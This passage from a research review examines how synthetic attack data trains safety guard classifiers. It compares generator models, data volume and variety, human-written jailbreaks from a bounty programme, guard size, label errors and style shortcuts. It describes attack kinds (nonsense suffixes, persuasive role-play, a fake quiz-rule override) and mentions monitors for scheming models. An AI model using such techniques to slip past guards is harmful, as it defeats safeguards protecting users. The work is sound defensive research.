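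Collecting 100,000 requests takes about 770,000 attempts at a yield of 13% and about 103,000 at 97%. The extra attempts can cancel the savings from using a small model. If running costs are proportional to parameter count and generating a refusal costs as much as generating a request, a 2-billion-parameter model with a 13% yield costs about as much per request collected as a 15-billion-parameter model that never refuses.

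Refusals also skew the topics of the synthetic attacks. A model probably refuses the most dangerous topics most often, so a guard would be trained on many insults and few attacks involving weapons. The helpful-only model that Sharma and colleagues used avoids most of this skew.

HarmAug's comparison includes a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on harmful examples, which gives some idea of how much removing refusals helps once a workaround is in place. The guard trained on its data matched the AUPRC of the guard trained on data from ordinary Mistral 7B. However, Lee and colleagues report a yield only for Gemma. If the workaround was less effective on the other models, the training sets they generated may have contained more refusals and fewer usable requests, which would be another reason for Gemma's lead.

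Generators lose output to formatting errors as well as refusals. In an October 2026 study of stronger generators, described below, Llama 3.3 70B lost about two-thirds of its output in one procedure because it didn't follow the required format.

### More requests, and choices that mattered more

Lee and colleagues also varied the number of synthetic examples from 20,000 to 100,000. The average AUPRC rose throughout, but each increase added less than the one before. They suggest that the generator repeats itself, since it writes each request without access to its earlier ones.

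The team measured variety by grouping requests with similar meanings. The original data formed 65 clusters, and adding the synthetic data raised the count to 332. This suggests that the generator added new subjects, although the larger amount of data could also have raised the count, because the clustering method looks for dense groups of points and more data can create them. Comparing sets of equal size would be more informative. The team counted clusters only for Gemma, so the results don't show whether its requests were more varied than those of the other generators.

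Several decisions unrelated to the generator had larger effects than the 0.024 between the best and worst of the six:

- Leaving out the copies of each request with an empty reply lowered average AUPRC from 0.836 to 0.763. That is worse than the 0.796 of a guard trained with no synthetic data at all, though leaving them out also removed a third of the synthetic items.
- Replacing the 435-million-parameter student with a 71-million-parameter version lowered it to 0.759.
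- Among students of 335 to 494 million parameters, the choice of model family moved it from 0.706 to 0.836.

A developer copying this recipe would therefore gain more from choosing the guard carefully than from choosing among small generators.

### Later studies with stronger generators

Few later papers on guards change only the generator. *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (2025), for example, trains a generator and a guard against each other. Its comparison of base models changes the guard and keeps the data fixed, and average English F1 scores range from 74.9% to 76.2%. *SingGuard-NSFA* compares data sources, and Lakara and colleagues compare ways of prompting one generator. Since Peng and colleagues, nobody seems to have published a controlled comparison of generators larger than 8 billion parameters for training a standalone guard, though two studies come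 close.

*ExpGuard* (2026) describes a guard for finance, medicine and law that can judge replies. In one experiment, its developers replaced the model that wrote the harmful replies, Mistral 7B, with the newer Mistral Small, which has 24 billion parameters. They kept the proportions of safe and unsafe labels the same. The change raised F1 on their own specialist test from 92.7%. They attribute the gain to more realistic harmful replies on specialised subjects. But they kept the 7-billion-parameter model for their main dataset because its style seems closer to that of public benchmarks, many of which contain text from older or smaller models.

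The developers attribute the gain to quality and the public benchmark results to style. Style could explain both if the replies in the specialist test came from newer models. In either case, which generator is better depends on whose replies the guard will judge. The experiment changed the model that wrote the replies but kept the same prompts, so it didn't directly test which model should write the attacks.

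In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026), the independent researcher Checkervarty compared four much stronger generators. He trained activation probes, which are small classifiers that take a language model's internal state as input instead of its text, to detect harmful replies, high-stakes situations, or replies that follow the user's instruction. For each task, each generator wrote 600 labelled conversations from a short prompt and another 600 from a detailed prompt that described the test data.

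The measure is AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. The table shows results with the detailed prompt and 590 training examples, alongside those of the other two studies. Checkervarty doesn't give a size for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

| Study | What the generators wrote | Measure | Result by generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Harmful requests | Average AUPRC | Gemma 2B 0.836; Phi 3.8B 0.822; Llama 2 7B 0.821; Mistral 7B 0.821; Llama 3.1 Instruct 8B 0.819; Llama 3.1 base 8B 0.812 |
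| *ExpGuard* | Harmful replies | F1, specialist test | Mistral 7B 92.7%; Mistral Small 24B higher |
| Checkervarty, harmful replies | Conversations | AUROC | Llama 70B 0.857; GPT-OSS 120B 0.896; Nemotron 550B 0.905; DeepSeek 0.907 |
| Checkervarty, high-stakes situations | Conversations | AUROC | Llama 70B 0.948; GPT-OSS 120B 0.926; Nemotron 550B 0.931; DeepSeek 0.928 |
| Checkervarty, instruction following | Conversations | AUROC | Llama 70B 0.879; GPT-OSS 120B 0.841; Nemotron 550B 0.710; DeepSeek 0.932 |

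Scores rise with model size from Llama to Nemotron on detecting harmful replies, the task most like what a guard model does. But the rise disappears with the short prompt, where the same three models score 0.891, 0.871 and 0.892. The order reverses on instruction following, and the 550-billion-parameter model is by far the worst of the four.

The ranking also changes with the amount of data, so a small trial can lead to the wrong choice of generator for a larger set. On instruction following, a probe trained on 80 examples from Llama scored 0.803, while one trained on 80 from DeepSeek scored 0.724. At 590 examples, the DeepSeek probe led by about 0.05.

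Checkervarty fitted a curve to each probe's scores at different training sizes and estimated the level the scores were approaching. The choice of generator explained almost none of the variation in that level across 383 curves. However, the analysis counts only effects that are consistent across tasks. A generator that helps on one task and hurts on another adds nothing to the generator's share, and most of its effect ends up in the unexplained 59%. The finding means that no generator was better everywhere. The choice could still matter a great deal to a developer with one particular task, as the gap between 0.710 and 0.932 on instruction following shows.

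Each generator wrote only one set per task and prompt, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The tests contain no jailbreaks, except any that happen to be in the public data. A probe that uses a large model's internal state may also depend less on its training examples than a guard that has to learn from text. The study is therefore better evidence against a simple rule about model size than in favor of any of the four models.

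Checkervarty also mixed the generators' output, which is relevant to *SingGuard-NSFA*'s use of 74 generators. Combining four sets of 50 examples raised the score on high-stakes situations from 0.838 to 0.939, though it also quadrupled the data. For harmful replies, mixing made little difference. On instruction following, the mixture did worse than Llama's examples alone on four of the six tests, despite being four times as large.

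## What more data, more variety and real attacks add

Checkervarty's mixtures changed the number of generators and the number of examples together, so we can't tell which change mattered. Other teams kept the generator fixed and changed the amount of training data, its variety or the size of the guard. More data usually helped, but a guard already trained on many thousands of examples improved by only a few points when given far more. In one experiment, adding a small set of attacks unlike the rest of the training data helped far more than its size would suggest.

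### Training-set size in Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma and colleagues measured the share of jailbreak attempts that their classifiers detected. They kept false alarms within the limits described earlier, so a classifier couldn't score better just by refusing more. They ran three sets of experiments and measured data volume in tokens (words or pieces of words).

| What changed | Range | What stayed fixed |
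|---|---|---|
| Size of the classifier | Five sizes from the Claude 3 Sonnet series | Amount of training data |
| Amount of training data | From 1/64 of the full set to the full set | The model used as the classifier, Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Number of text transformations | 1 to 66 for the prompt classifier, 0 to 11 for the reply classifier | Amount of training data, at a quarter of the full set |

Detection generally rose in all three. The team calls the improvement from more data substantial, but plots the detection rates without listing them. The improvement is over six doublings of the training set, so it is little guide to the effect of one more doubling. Part of the gain may also come from longer training. Peng and colleagues repeated their smaller sets to equalise the number of training steps, but this team doesn't describe doing so.

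All three experiments used the same generation method, so the curves can't show whether a developer should spend money on a stronger generator or on more data.

In a separate experiment, Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers with and without synthetic harmless examples based on their list of permitted topics. Both versions also trained on the same pool of ordinary harmless text. Including the synthetic examples improved robustness by over 40%. A classifier with fewer false alarms can use a stricter threshold, so a developer whose classifier misses too many attacks may need more varied harmless prompts.

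More attacks can also make the data worse. Attacks written from descriptions of known techniques improved the team's first system, but the team left them out of the later classifiers because the "benign" examples that came with them were too similar to the forbidden categories.

### What 240,000 synthetic examples added in Libra

*Libra* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard that judges replies to Chinese prompts. Qwen2.5-32B wrote harmful queries, several smaller models answered them, and two models labelled the answers. The team kept about 240,000 examples on which both labellers agreed.

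A second set had about 18,000 examples, with queries from Safety-Prompts, an existing Chinese collection. Chen and colleagues chose examples on which the two labellers disagreed and had GPT-4o, a stronger model, relabel them. They call this set real data, but language models wrote the replies, and they don't say who wrote the queries.

The table gives the guard's accuracy on three kinds of test data. The average weights them equally.

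| Training data | Average | Real queries | Synthetic queries | Translated from English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18,000 real | 83.5% | 85.0% | 77.0% | 88.5% |
| 240,000 synthetic | 84.6% | 85.1% | 78.9% | 89.9% |
| Both, mixed together | 84.9% | 85.5% | 79.1% | 90.2% |
| Synthetic first, then real | 86.5% | 85.3% | 83.0% | 91.1% |

As Chen and colleagues increased the synthetic data, average accuracy rose from 83.5% to 86.5%. These figures match the first and last rows, so the curve apparently runs from no synthetic data to all of it, with training on the real set at the end. If so, adding 240,000 synthetic examples to 18,000 real ones raised the guard's average accuracy by three percentage points.

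Accuracy rose by only 0.3 points on the real queries in the test, compared with six points on the synthetic ones, which came from the same kind of process as the training data. The 0.3-point gain is smaller than the sampling error, which is about one point for the 1,262 real queries. A developer who tested only on synthetic queries would have greatly overestimated the benefit for queries like those in Safety-Prompts.

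Adding the real set after the synthetic data raised the average by 1.8 points. Per example, this is about eight times the gain from the synthetic set, but the real examples were also harder and had a better labeller. When the team used easy examples instead, the average rose only about half as much, to 85.6%.

Synthetic data helped far more when there was little real data. With the smallest real set tested, the guard scored 67.5% without synthetic data and 82.5% with it. The figures from this curve may be slightly off, because the paper's text gives 87.5% for the same guard with the most real data, a point higher than its tables. Peng and colleagues' ninefold reduction in ASR also started from almost no data, a single example of each attack strategy.

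Training the guard to follow each label with an explanation raised the average from 81.8% to 86.5%, a larger gain than the one from the 240,000 synthetic examples. Training on the two sets in sequence instead of mixing them added 1.6 points.

### Why near-duplicates flatten the curve

A generator that keeps returning to the same scenarios adds less and less with each new batch. Suppose the broadcaster's generator knows 200 story plots and picks one at random for each prompt. With S plots and n prompts, the expected number of different plots in the training set is

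S × [1 − (1 − 1/S)ⁿ]

Now suppose that the broadcaster buys half of its prompts from a second generator, which knows 200 other plots.

| Prompts in total | Plots from one generator | Plots from two generators |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 79 | 89 |
| 1,000 | 199 | 367 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 400 |

With one generator, going from 100 to 1,000 prompts adds 120 plots, but going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds only one. Adding a second generator makes little difference at 100 prompts but nearly doubles the number of plots at 1,000. This is one reason a small trial can understate the value of variety.

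Real generators produce some plots often and others rarely, so new plots keep appearing slowly, and the curve flattens without becoming level. Two generators trained on similar text will also share many plots. Lee and colleagues suspected this kind of repetition when the gains from additional HarmAug requests shrank.

Transformations such as translation or paraphrase also add variety without adding prompts. If the broadcaster translates half of its thousand stories into Welsh, the training set still has a thousand prompts and about 199 plots but now covers two languages. This helps against attacks from viewers who write in Welsh, but not against tricks that involve no story. Using many generators, such as the 74 in *SingGuard-NSFA*, may add both plots and wordings, depending on how much the generators differ.

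### Measurements that separate volume from variety

The transformation experiment in Constitutional Classifiers comes closest to isolating the effect of variety. Every classifier trained on the same number of tokens, and detection generally rose with the number of transformations applied to the text. Some test attacks used the same transformations as the training data, so Sharma and colleagues also plotted results on held-out attacks.

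Those results are informative only for the classifier that reads prompts. The reply classifier did better on the held-out attacks than on the full set. The team points out that the unfamiliar techniques changed the prompts, so the replies weren't necessarily unfamiliar. The held-out jailbreaks also tended to make the target model answer less competently, which may have made its replies look suspicious.

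*PSRT* (2025) reports the opposite test, adding examples without adding variety. Its method supplies ready-made reasoning to speed up guards that reason before they decide. The guards were trained on random samples of 2,500 to 40,000 examples from a single dataset, and larger samples brought no significant improvement on four public tests. These guards came from the existing GuardReasoner series, so they presumably knew the task already. The experiment therefore shows how little data such a guard needs to adapt to a new procedure, and a guard trained from scratch might need much more.

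*GuardNet* (2026), which describes a detector built from several small neural networks, attributes the detector's improvement to the diversity of its training data more than the volume. An early version did well on data like its training set but had an F1 of only 0.46 on an unseen dataset. The developers then added datasets with more languages, more attack techniques and subtler attacks. Later, they kept the same data but changed the methods that discourage memorisation, which raised F1 by 0.048. A round of additional training raised it by 0.023. But these comparisons used only 50 machine-written test prompts, so each gain may reflect different results on just one or two prompts. The new datasets also added examples, so the conclusion about diversity is plausible but poorly supported.

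More varied data does not always help with unfamiliar inputs. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026), researchers trained guards to detect misbehaviour by language models, adding data from other kinds of failure to a base set, and measured recall on kinds missing from training. The extra data consistently helped guards detect scheming, in which a model deceives people to pursue a hidden goal, but on other tests it had little effect or reduced recall. It increased both volume and variety, so neither reliably produced a guard that generalised. A new source probably helps when it shares something with the attacks the guard will meet, which the number of sources doesn't measure.

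The effect of variety may also depend on the generator. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) reports that the number of synthetic sources and the size of the generators jointly affect how well fine-tuned language models resist attacks. The experiments tested models that write text, so the finding may not hold for safety classifiers. But it suggests that a test of generator size with only one source might give a different result with several.

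### Attacks written by people

A developer can also spend the generator's budget on attacks written by people. Silverstein, Golub and colleagues claim in *SusFactor* that a small number of these attacks brings disproportionate gains. They work for 0DIN, which pays security researchers for new jailbreaks and sells the data, so they have a commercial interest in this claim.

Their guard has 560 million parameters and reads only prompts. Its 68,935 training examples include 3,426 attacks from 0DIN's collection. These make up 5% of the data, which is the figure the company gives, and 18% of the attacks. The training procedure sampled them about twice as often as their number would imply. Silverstein and colleagues trained a second guard without the 0DIN attacks and tested both guards on 338 attacks and 100 harmless prompts from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark.

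| | With 0DIN's attacks | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks missed | 12.1% | 77.5% |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| AUROC | 0.954 | 0.733 |

The paper calls the first row the attack success rate, but that row counts attacks that the guard missed. All 338 attacks had already worked on some target model.

At the shared threshold of 0.5, the two guards flagged very different shares of harmless prompts, so the rise from 12.1% to 77.5% exaggerates the difference. The fall in AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, shows that the guard also became much worse at telling attacks from harmless prompts. On a second benchmark, WildGuardTest, AUROC fell less, from 0.878 to 0.800. The team says this is because the test resembles the public data that both guards trained on.

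The losses by type of attack weaken the case for human authorship. Most of them were on attacks in which a program adds a string of meaningless text to a plainly harmful request. Without 0DIN's data, the guard missed between 85% and 96% of these, depending on the method and the target model. On PAIR, whose attacks are fluent text written by a language model, the miss rate rose only from 11.6% to 31.9%.

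0DIN's collection includes attacks with meaningless suffixes, and the public training data may have contained few or none. If so, the guard needed examples of that strategy, and a program could have produced them. No guard in the experiment was trained on 3,426 synthetic attacks covering the same strategies. A developer would need that comparison to choose between a bounty programme and a generator.

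The team trained each guard only once and gives no margin of error for the comparison. Both guards started from a model that 0DIN had trained to recognise similar jailbreaks, to help staff find duplicate submissions. If that training used 0DIN's own attacks, the second guard had some exposure to them, and the comparison may understate their value. Outsiders can't repeat the training because the data is private.

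Human attacks are expensive. Anthropic paid $95,000 in its first paid programme and received 113 reports, or about $840 per report. But people can supply strategies that no one has described to a generator yet. A developer can buy a few examples of each new strategy and have a generator write the variants, as in rapid response, so it doesn't have to spend its whole budget on one source.

### The size of the guard

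A developer can also use a larger guard. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) tested classifiers with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters on tasks such as detecting spam. Before the classifiers were trained on attacks, larger ones were not reliably harder to fool. In classifying film reviews, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But in detecting spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million.

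The team then used adversarial training, which repeatedly attacks a classifier and trains it on the results. Each round added 200 new attacks optimised against the current version of the classifier, then trained the classifier on 1,000 examples, some of them ordinary text. After five rounds, the attack success rate on several tasks fell from above 90% to below 20%. Larger classifiers needed fewer rounds, and so fewer attacks, to reach a given level of robustness, but they needed more computation in total because each round took more.

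A developer with few attacks and plenty of computing power might therefore choose a larger guard, while one who can easily get more attacks might do better to train a small guard for longer.

These attacks differ a good deal from synthetic jailbreaks. Each one adds 10 or 25 tokens, chosen at random or by optimisation, to a text the classifier gets right, and succeeds if the classifier then gets it wrong. They resemble the meaningless suffixes in the SusFactor test much more than a story or role-play written by a language model. The classifiers also faced new attacks in every round, aimed at their current weaknesses, while a guard trained on synthetic data usually gets a fixed set. The general relationship between size and the number of attacks needed may carry over to guard models, but we have no reason to expect the same numbers.

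Even with such simple attacks, training on strong ones worked better than training on weak ones. Classifiers trained against the strongest attack also resisted a weaker one. When Howe and colleagues trained classifiers on random tokens and tested them with the strongest attack, its success rate against small models fell from above 95% to below 75%, and large models gained little. This supports the expectation that better attacks make better training data, but the better attacks here were optimised against the classifier itself, which a general-purpose generator doesn't do.

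Larger models also did better against some unfamiliar attacks. When the team moved the added tokens from the end of the text to a point 90% of the way through, the large models kept most of their robustness, while the small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When the tokens came at the beginning, no model reliably resisted them.

Results from guard models point the same way. Sharma and colleagues found that robustness rose consistently across their five classifier sizes with the training data fixed. For prompts, larger classifiers also lost less on unfamiliar attacks. In Libra, accuracy rose with the size of the guard:

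| Guard's parameters | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 81.5% | 83.9% | 84.8% | 85.2% | 86.8% |

The largest guard scores 5.3 points higher than the smallest, while adding 240,000 synthetic examples raised a 14-billion-parameter guard's score by three points. The first tripling of size, from 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, accounts for nearly half of the 5.3-point gap.

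A larger guard may also wrongly flag fewer harmless prompts on difficult subjects. Sharma and colleagues' classifiers flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU but 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder exam. At equal robustness, larger classifiers generally flagged fewer of these questions. More synthetic data may not fix such errors if the guard has not learned enough chemistry to tell advanced questions from dangerous ones.

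But a larger guard needs more computation on every prompt, while training data only has to be produced once. Anthropic reduced this computation by improving the rest of the system. Sharma and colleagues replaced classifiers based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with improved ones based on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, which were as robust and refused fewer harmless requests. Cunningham and colleagues later combined two-stage screening with very small classifiers that read the target model's internal state. This cut computation by a factor of 40 compared with running one large classifier on every exchange.

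## Why a better attacker may not be a better source of training data

The classifiers in Howe and colleagues' study learned more from strong attacks than from weak ones, but those attacks had been optimised against the classifiers themselves. A general-purpose generator is usually called strong because it scores well on exams. The argument that such a model also writes better training data has three premises:

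1. More capable models write more successful attacks.
2. More successful attacks expose more of the guard's errors.
3. Training the guard on its errors removes them.

There is good evidence that more capable models attack better. The other two premises are true only under certain conditions. This may help explain why HarmAug's smallest generator could produce its best guard by AUPRC.

### Capable models do attack better

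Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. They first removed the attackers' safety training, so that refusals wouldn't distort the comparison. An attacker's average success rate rose almost linearly with its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with a correlation above 0.88. (Another passage in the paper gives the figure as above 0.84, which is still strong.)

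Success against a particular target depended on the gap between the two models. The team defined the gap as

δ = ln[a ÷ (1 − a)] − ln[t ÷ (1 − t)]

where a and t are the attacker's and target's MMLU-Pro scores as fractions. Their median curve for ASR is

ASR = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(0.79 − 1.73δ))

For a target that scores 50%, the curve predicts the following.

| Attacker's score | 30% | 50% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
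|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted ASR | 9% | 31% | 66% | 83% | 95% |

Replacing an attacker that scores 30% with one that scores 50% more than triples the ASR, but going from 80% to 90% raises it by only about a seventh. So even if successful attacks were exactly the training data a guard needed, a developer whose generator is already far ahead of the target model would gain little from a better one. The strongest attacker in the study scored about 62%, so the last three columns rest on the assumption that the curve depends only on the gap between attacker and target. The team fitted that curve partly on weaker targets.

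These rates also come from conditions that favored the attackers. An attack counted as successful if any of up to 25 attempts worked, and the team used each pair's best result from four attack methods. The attackers received the target's replies and revised their prompts in response. A generator that writes training data usually gets no such feedback, and the developer may train the classifier on every prompt, including the failures.

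Scores in social-science subjects such as psychology predicted attacking skill better than scores in science and engineering. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that good attackers rely on persuasion, though they note that a correlation can't prove it. A developer who chooses a generator for its knowledge of chemistry may therefore not get the best attacker.

### Fooling the target model and fooling the guard

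That study had no guard between the attackers and the targets. An attack is useful for training only if it contains something the guard hasn't already learned, and success against the target is a poor measure of that.

Suppose a guard gives an attack a probability p of being harmful. Under the usual training loss, −ln p, the attack pushes the guard's raw score (before conversion to a probability) up in proportion to 1 − p. This factor is 0.01 for an attack the guard already scores at 0.99 and 0.95 for one it scores at 0.05, so the guard learns about as much from one badly missed attack as from 95 that it already catches with confidence. The most informative attacks lie near the guard's decision boundary, where it switches from allowing to blocking, or on the wrong side of it.

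An attack can be far from that boundary and still fool the target. For example, a viewer might send the broadcaster's chatbot a long speech claiming that the quiz rules have changed and it may now reveal the answers. This might work on the chatbot, but a guard trained to spot requests for quiz answers would easily block it. In the invented figures below, the generator that is better at fooling the chatbot finds fewer of the guard's errors.

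| | Strong generator | Weak generator |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts written | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Prompts that get an answer with the guard switched off | 800 | 400 |
| Of those, prompts the guard misses | 40 | 120 |

This could happen if the broadcaster had already trained the guard on similar polished stories. With a different guard, the strong generator could easily have the better numbers, since its requests may be subtler.

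The SusFactor experiment provides evidence that an attack can have one kind of success without the other. All its test attacks had worked on some target model. But the guard trained without 0DIN's data missed a far larger share of the attacks in which a program had added meaningless text than of the fluent ones a language model had written, even though the program has no general capability.

So the second premise is safest when a developer measures an attack's quality against the guard itself, as Howe and colleagues did. The developer still has to check that the attacks obtain harmful output, because if a prompt gets past the guard but produces nothing harmful, the guard's error isn't worth much effort to fix.

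### Label errors among the hardest examples

The third premise assumes that the guard is wrong whenever its classification differs from the label. But the label may be wrong instead, and mislabeled examples are concentrated among those that seem most useful.

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 prompts labelled as attacks, of which 50 are actually harmless. The guard misses 10% of the 950 real attacks and correctly passes 90% of the 50 harmless prompts. The developer sees 140 apparent misses, 95 real and 45 caused by bad labels, so about a third of them are correct decisions. If the guard improves until it misses only 2% of real attacks but still passes 45 of the harmless prompts, there are 64 apparent misses, of which 19 are real. The other 45, or 70%, are label errors, and training on them would teach the guard to block harmless prompts.

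Loss can't distinguish real attacks from harmless prompts wrongly labelled as attacks, because both have the same loss when the classifier gives them the same score. When Ilin and colleagues rewarded a generator for producing examples with high loss, it learned to produce mislabelled examples. They also report that the gains from fine-tuning a generator on hard examples tended to stop after one round.

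One remedy is to discard the examples with the highest loss. The same team tried a version of this on existing training data, using a modified loss that spreads the examples into separate groups. In a public dataset, suspected errors appeared as a third group beside the two ordinary classes. Removing these examples raised the guard's F1 on all four tests, including from 0.49 to 0.59 on ToxicChat, but AUPRC fell slightly on two. The rule may have removed some real attacks along with the errors, since both can have a high loss.

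A stronger generator can make this problem better or worse. It follows instructions more reliably, so it should write fewer "attacks" that contain no harmful request. But its successful attacks may be subtle enough to mislead the labeller, a risk already noted for HarmAug. HarmAug's labeller, Llama Guard 3, caught only about a fifth of harmful prompts in Young's tests. HarmAug's requests are more direct than many of those prompts, so Llama Guard 3 probably labelled them more accurately.

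Using a larger model to label the data may not help. Young found that the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 classified 59.9% of prompts correctly and the 8-billion-parameter version 48.4%. Google's ShieldGemma showed the same pattern, with 62.4% for the 2-billion-parameter model and 54.7% for the 9-billion-parameter one. These results are only weak evidence that smaller guards judge better, because the smaller guards may have scored higher by blocking more. About 65% of the prompts were harmful, so a guard that blocked everything would have scored higher than all four.

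### Learning the generator's style

A guard can also classify every training example correctly by recognising only machine-like phrasing, as Fence's single-pass guard perhaps did. Its training loss then falls to almost zero, and it learns little from the remaining examples. A stronger generator doesn't necessarily fix this, because its prose can be as recognisable as a weak one's.

The best evidence for this mechanism comes from preference training, a different kind of safety training, so it is only an analogy. The model sees two replies to a prompt and learns to favour the preferred one over the rejected one. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters this way and attacked each with harmful requests. They kept the same 10,000 training prompts and changed only the source of the replies. The ASRs below are averages over the six models.

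| Preferred reply | Rejected reply | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-4o | Written by the model being trained | 54% |
| Written by a larger open model | Written by the model being trained | 55% |
| Preferred reply in an existing dataset | Written by the model being trained | 57% |
| Preferred reply in an existing dataset | Rejected reply in the same dataset | 26% |
| Best from six models of similar size | Worst from the same six | 28% |
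| Best from those six, GPT-4o and four larger models | Worst from the same eleven | 22% |
| Best from the model being trained | Worst from the same model | 14% |

The bad results all come from pairing one source's preferred replies with another source's rejected ones, and this mismatch seems to matter more than the strength of the model that wrote the replies. Results were just as bad in the third row, where the preferred replies came from Alpaca models, which are much weaker than GPT-4o. In the sixth row, adding GPT-4o and the larger models to the pool lowered the average ASR slightly.

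Wang and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell preferred replies from rejected ones. It separated GPT-4o's replies from the trained model's own almost perfectly, and the training loss on those pairs dropped close to zero within a few steps. They concluded that the models learned superficial differences instead of safety. The attack success rate was lowest when the two kinds of reply were moderately easy to separate. Pairs that were too similar probably carried too little information about safety.

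The team couldn't identify the superficial differences. In one set of runs, the ASR was 51%. It was 49% after matching the length of the replies, 60% after removing odd formatting, and 53% after matching relevance. Each ASR comes from only 100 replies, so these changes could be due to chance. The main result is firmer because all six models did better with their own replies than with GPT-4o's.

Unlike these models, guards don't write anything, so they have no outputs of their own to train on and the advice to use self-generated data doesn't directly apply. The warning about mixing sources is still relevant, because many guards train on machine-written attacks and human-written harmless prompts. Young found that guards did worse on new prompts, which is consistent with this kind of overfitting but doesn't show that a generator's style caused the drop.

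Synthetic data doesn't always teach shortcuts, however. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (Zhang and Pavlick, 2025) tested this on a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Models often take the shortcut of answering yes whenever every word of the second sentence appears in the first. Zhang and Pavlick expected synthetic examples to strengthen this shortcut. They had a fine-tuned Llama 2 model write about 1.8 million examples, then used samples of up to 73,080 to further train classifiers already trained on different amounts of human-written data.

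The habit did not get consistently worse, possibly because the synthetic set made the shortcut only slightly more reliable. Among examples with complete word overlap, the correct answer was yes in 92% of the synthetic ones and 90% of the human-written ones. Accuracy on a test designed to catch the shortcut fell while general accuracy rose in only one of the six starting conditions. Human-written examples still usually helped more or did less harm than synthetic ones.

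When Zhang and Pavlick chose synthetic examples in which the shortcut always worked, accuracy on items where it fails dropped towards zero. Much the same happens if the broadcaster trains its guard on a thousand story attacks and ten innocent requests for stories, because 99% of the stories are then attacks, whichever model wrote them. Adding a few hundred harmless stories would weaken the shortcut of treating stories as attacks, but using a better attack writer wouldn't. The study didn't vary the generator's ability, so we can't tell from it whether stronger models produce fewer shortcuts of other kinds.

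### Strong models as teachers in other tasks

Researchers have compared generators much more thoroughly for training general assistants than for training guards. These comparisons are also only indirect evidence about guards, because an assistant has to learn to write good answers, while a guard only has to give a score.

*Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) had 20 models answer the same 100,000 instructions. It trained five small base models on each set of answers, then measured how often a judge preferred the trained models' replies to those of a fixed baseline model. Within several families, a smaller model's answers were better training data than a larger one's. Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 was generally a better teacher than the 27-billion-parameter version, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 was better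 than the 405-billion-parameter version.

Size still helped in some cases. The two best teachers were Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters and the smaller Gemma. In a separate comparison, GPT-4 did worst, averaging 5.7% against 16.2% for the large Qwen model. The team suspects that the judges, which were also GPT models, gave GPT-4's shorter answers lower scores.

Xu and colleagues explain the results by compatibility. A small model may learn little from answers too far from what it can already produce, much as a university textbook may be no use to a primary-school pupil. They measure this by the base model's average loss, L, on the teacher's answers, and combine it with a quality score, r, from a separate model:

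adjusted score = r ÷ (1 + 3L)

The adjusted score's ranking of teachers had an average correlation of 0.89 with the true ranking. But the quality score alone reached 0.87, so compatibility added very little to the best measure of quality. Other scoring models averaged only 0.57 and 0.80. The study therefore supports measuring output quality more than it supports avoiding strong teachers.

Compatibility is also less likely to limit a guard, because a guard doesn't have to reproduce the text it reads. For example, a small guard can learn to flag text in a cipher that it can't write itself.

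Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Models as Synthetic Data Generators*, tested whether skill at solving problems predicts skill at generating training data. Their benchmark, AgoraBench, has each of six generators produce 10,000 examples in each of nine settings. The same 8-billion-parameter base model then trains on each set, and its score is

gap recovered = (trained model − base model) ÷ (reference model − base model) × 100%

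The reference is Meta's own fully trained version of the same model. The settings include writing new problems and answers, answering existing problems, and improving existing examples. Writing new problems is closest to generating synthetic attacks. The last column averages all nine settings.

| Generator | Problem-solving score | New maths examples | New code examples | New general instructions | All settings |
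|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.9 | 20.6% | 73.6% | 46.1% | 29.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.5 | 8.9% | 23.4% | 40.1% | 23.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 75.4 | 16.1% | 41.9% | 18.0% | 19.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 75.0 | 10.4% | 12.6% | 7.4% | 11.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 69.6 | 9.6% | 58.7% | 6.5% | 14.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.2 | 6.5% | 55.7% | 6.2% | 15.9% |

Among the Llama models, the overall ranking for data generation is the reverse of the ranking for problem-solving. Kim and colleagues found no strong relationship between the two skills. Problem-solving either explained less than a tenth of the variation in results or had no statistically significant relationship with them.

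The data support that finding only weakly. The overall averages in the table have a correlation of about 0.5, but with only six generators a correlation has to exceed about 0.8 to be significant, so the data can't rule out a moderate effect of capability. The best solver was also the best generator, and the Llama models rank in order of size for new maths and general instructions. The largest Llama's poor average for new examples comes entirely from code.

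The same team looked for properties of the data that would predict a generator's usefulness. Problem-solving ability, combined with measures such as the difficulty of the problems, the quality of the answers and the variety of both, explained about a third of the variation in usefulness, which is more than problem-solving ability explained alone. The team also trained on unfiltered output, so generators that make more mistakes may have looked worse than they would in a pipeline that checks its data.

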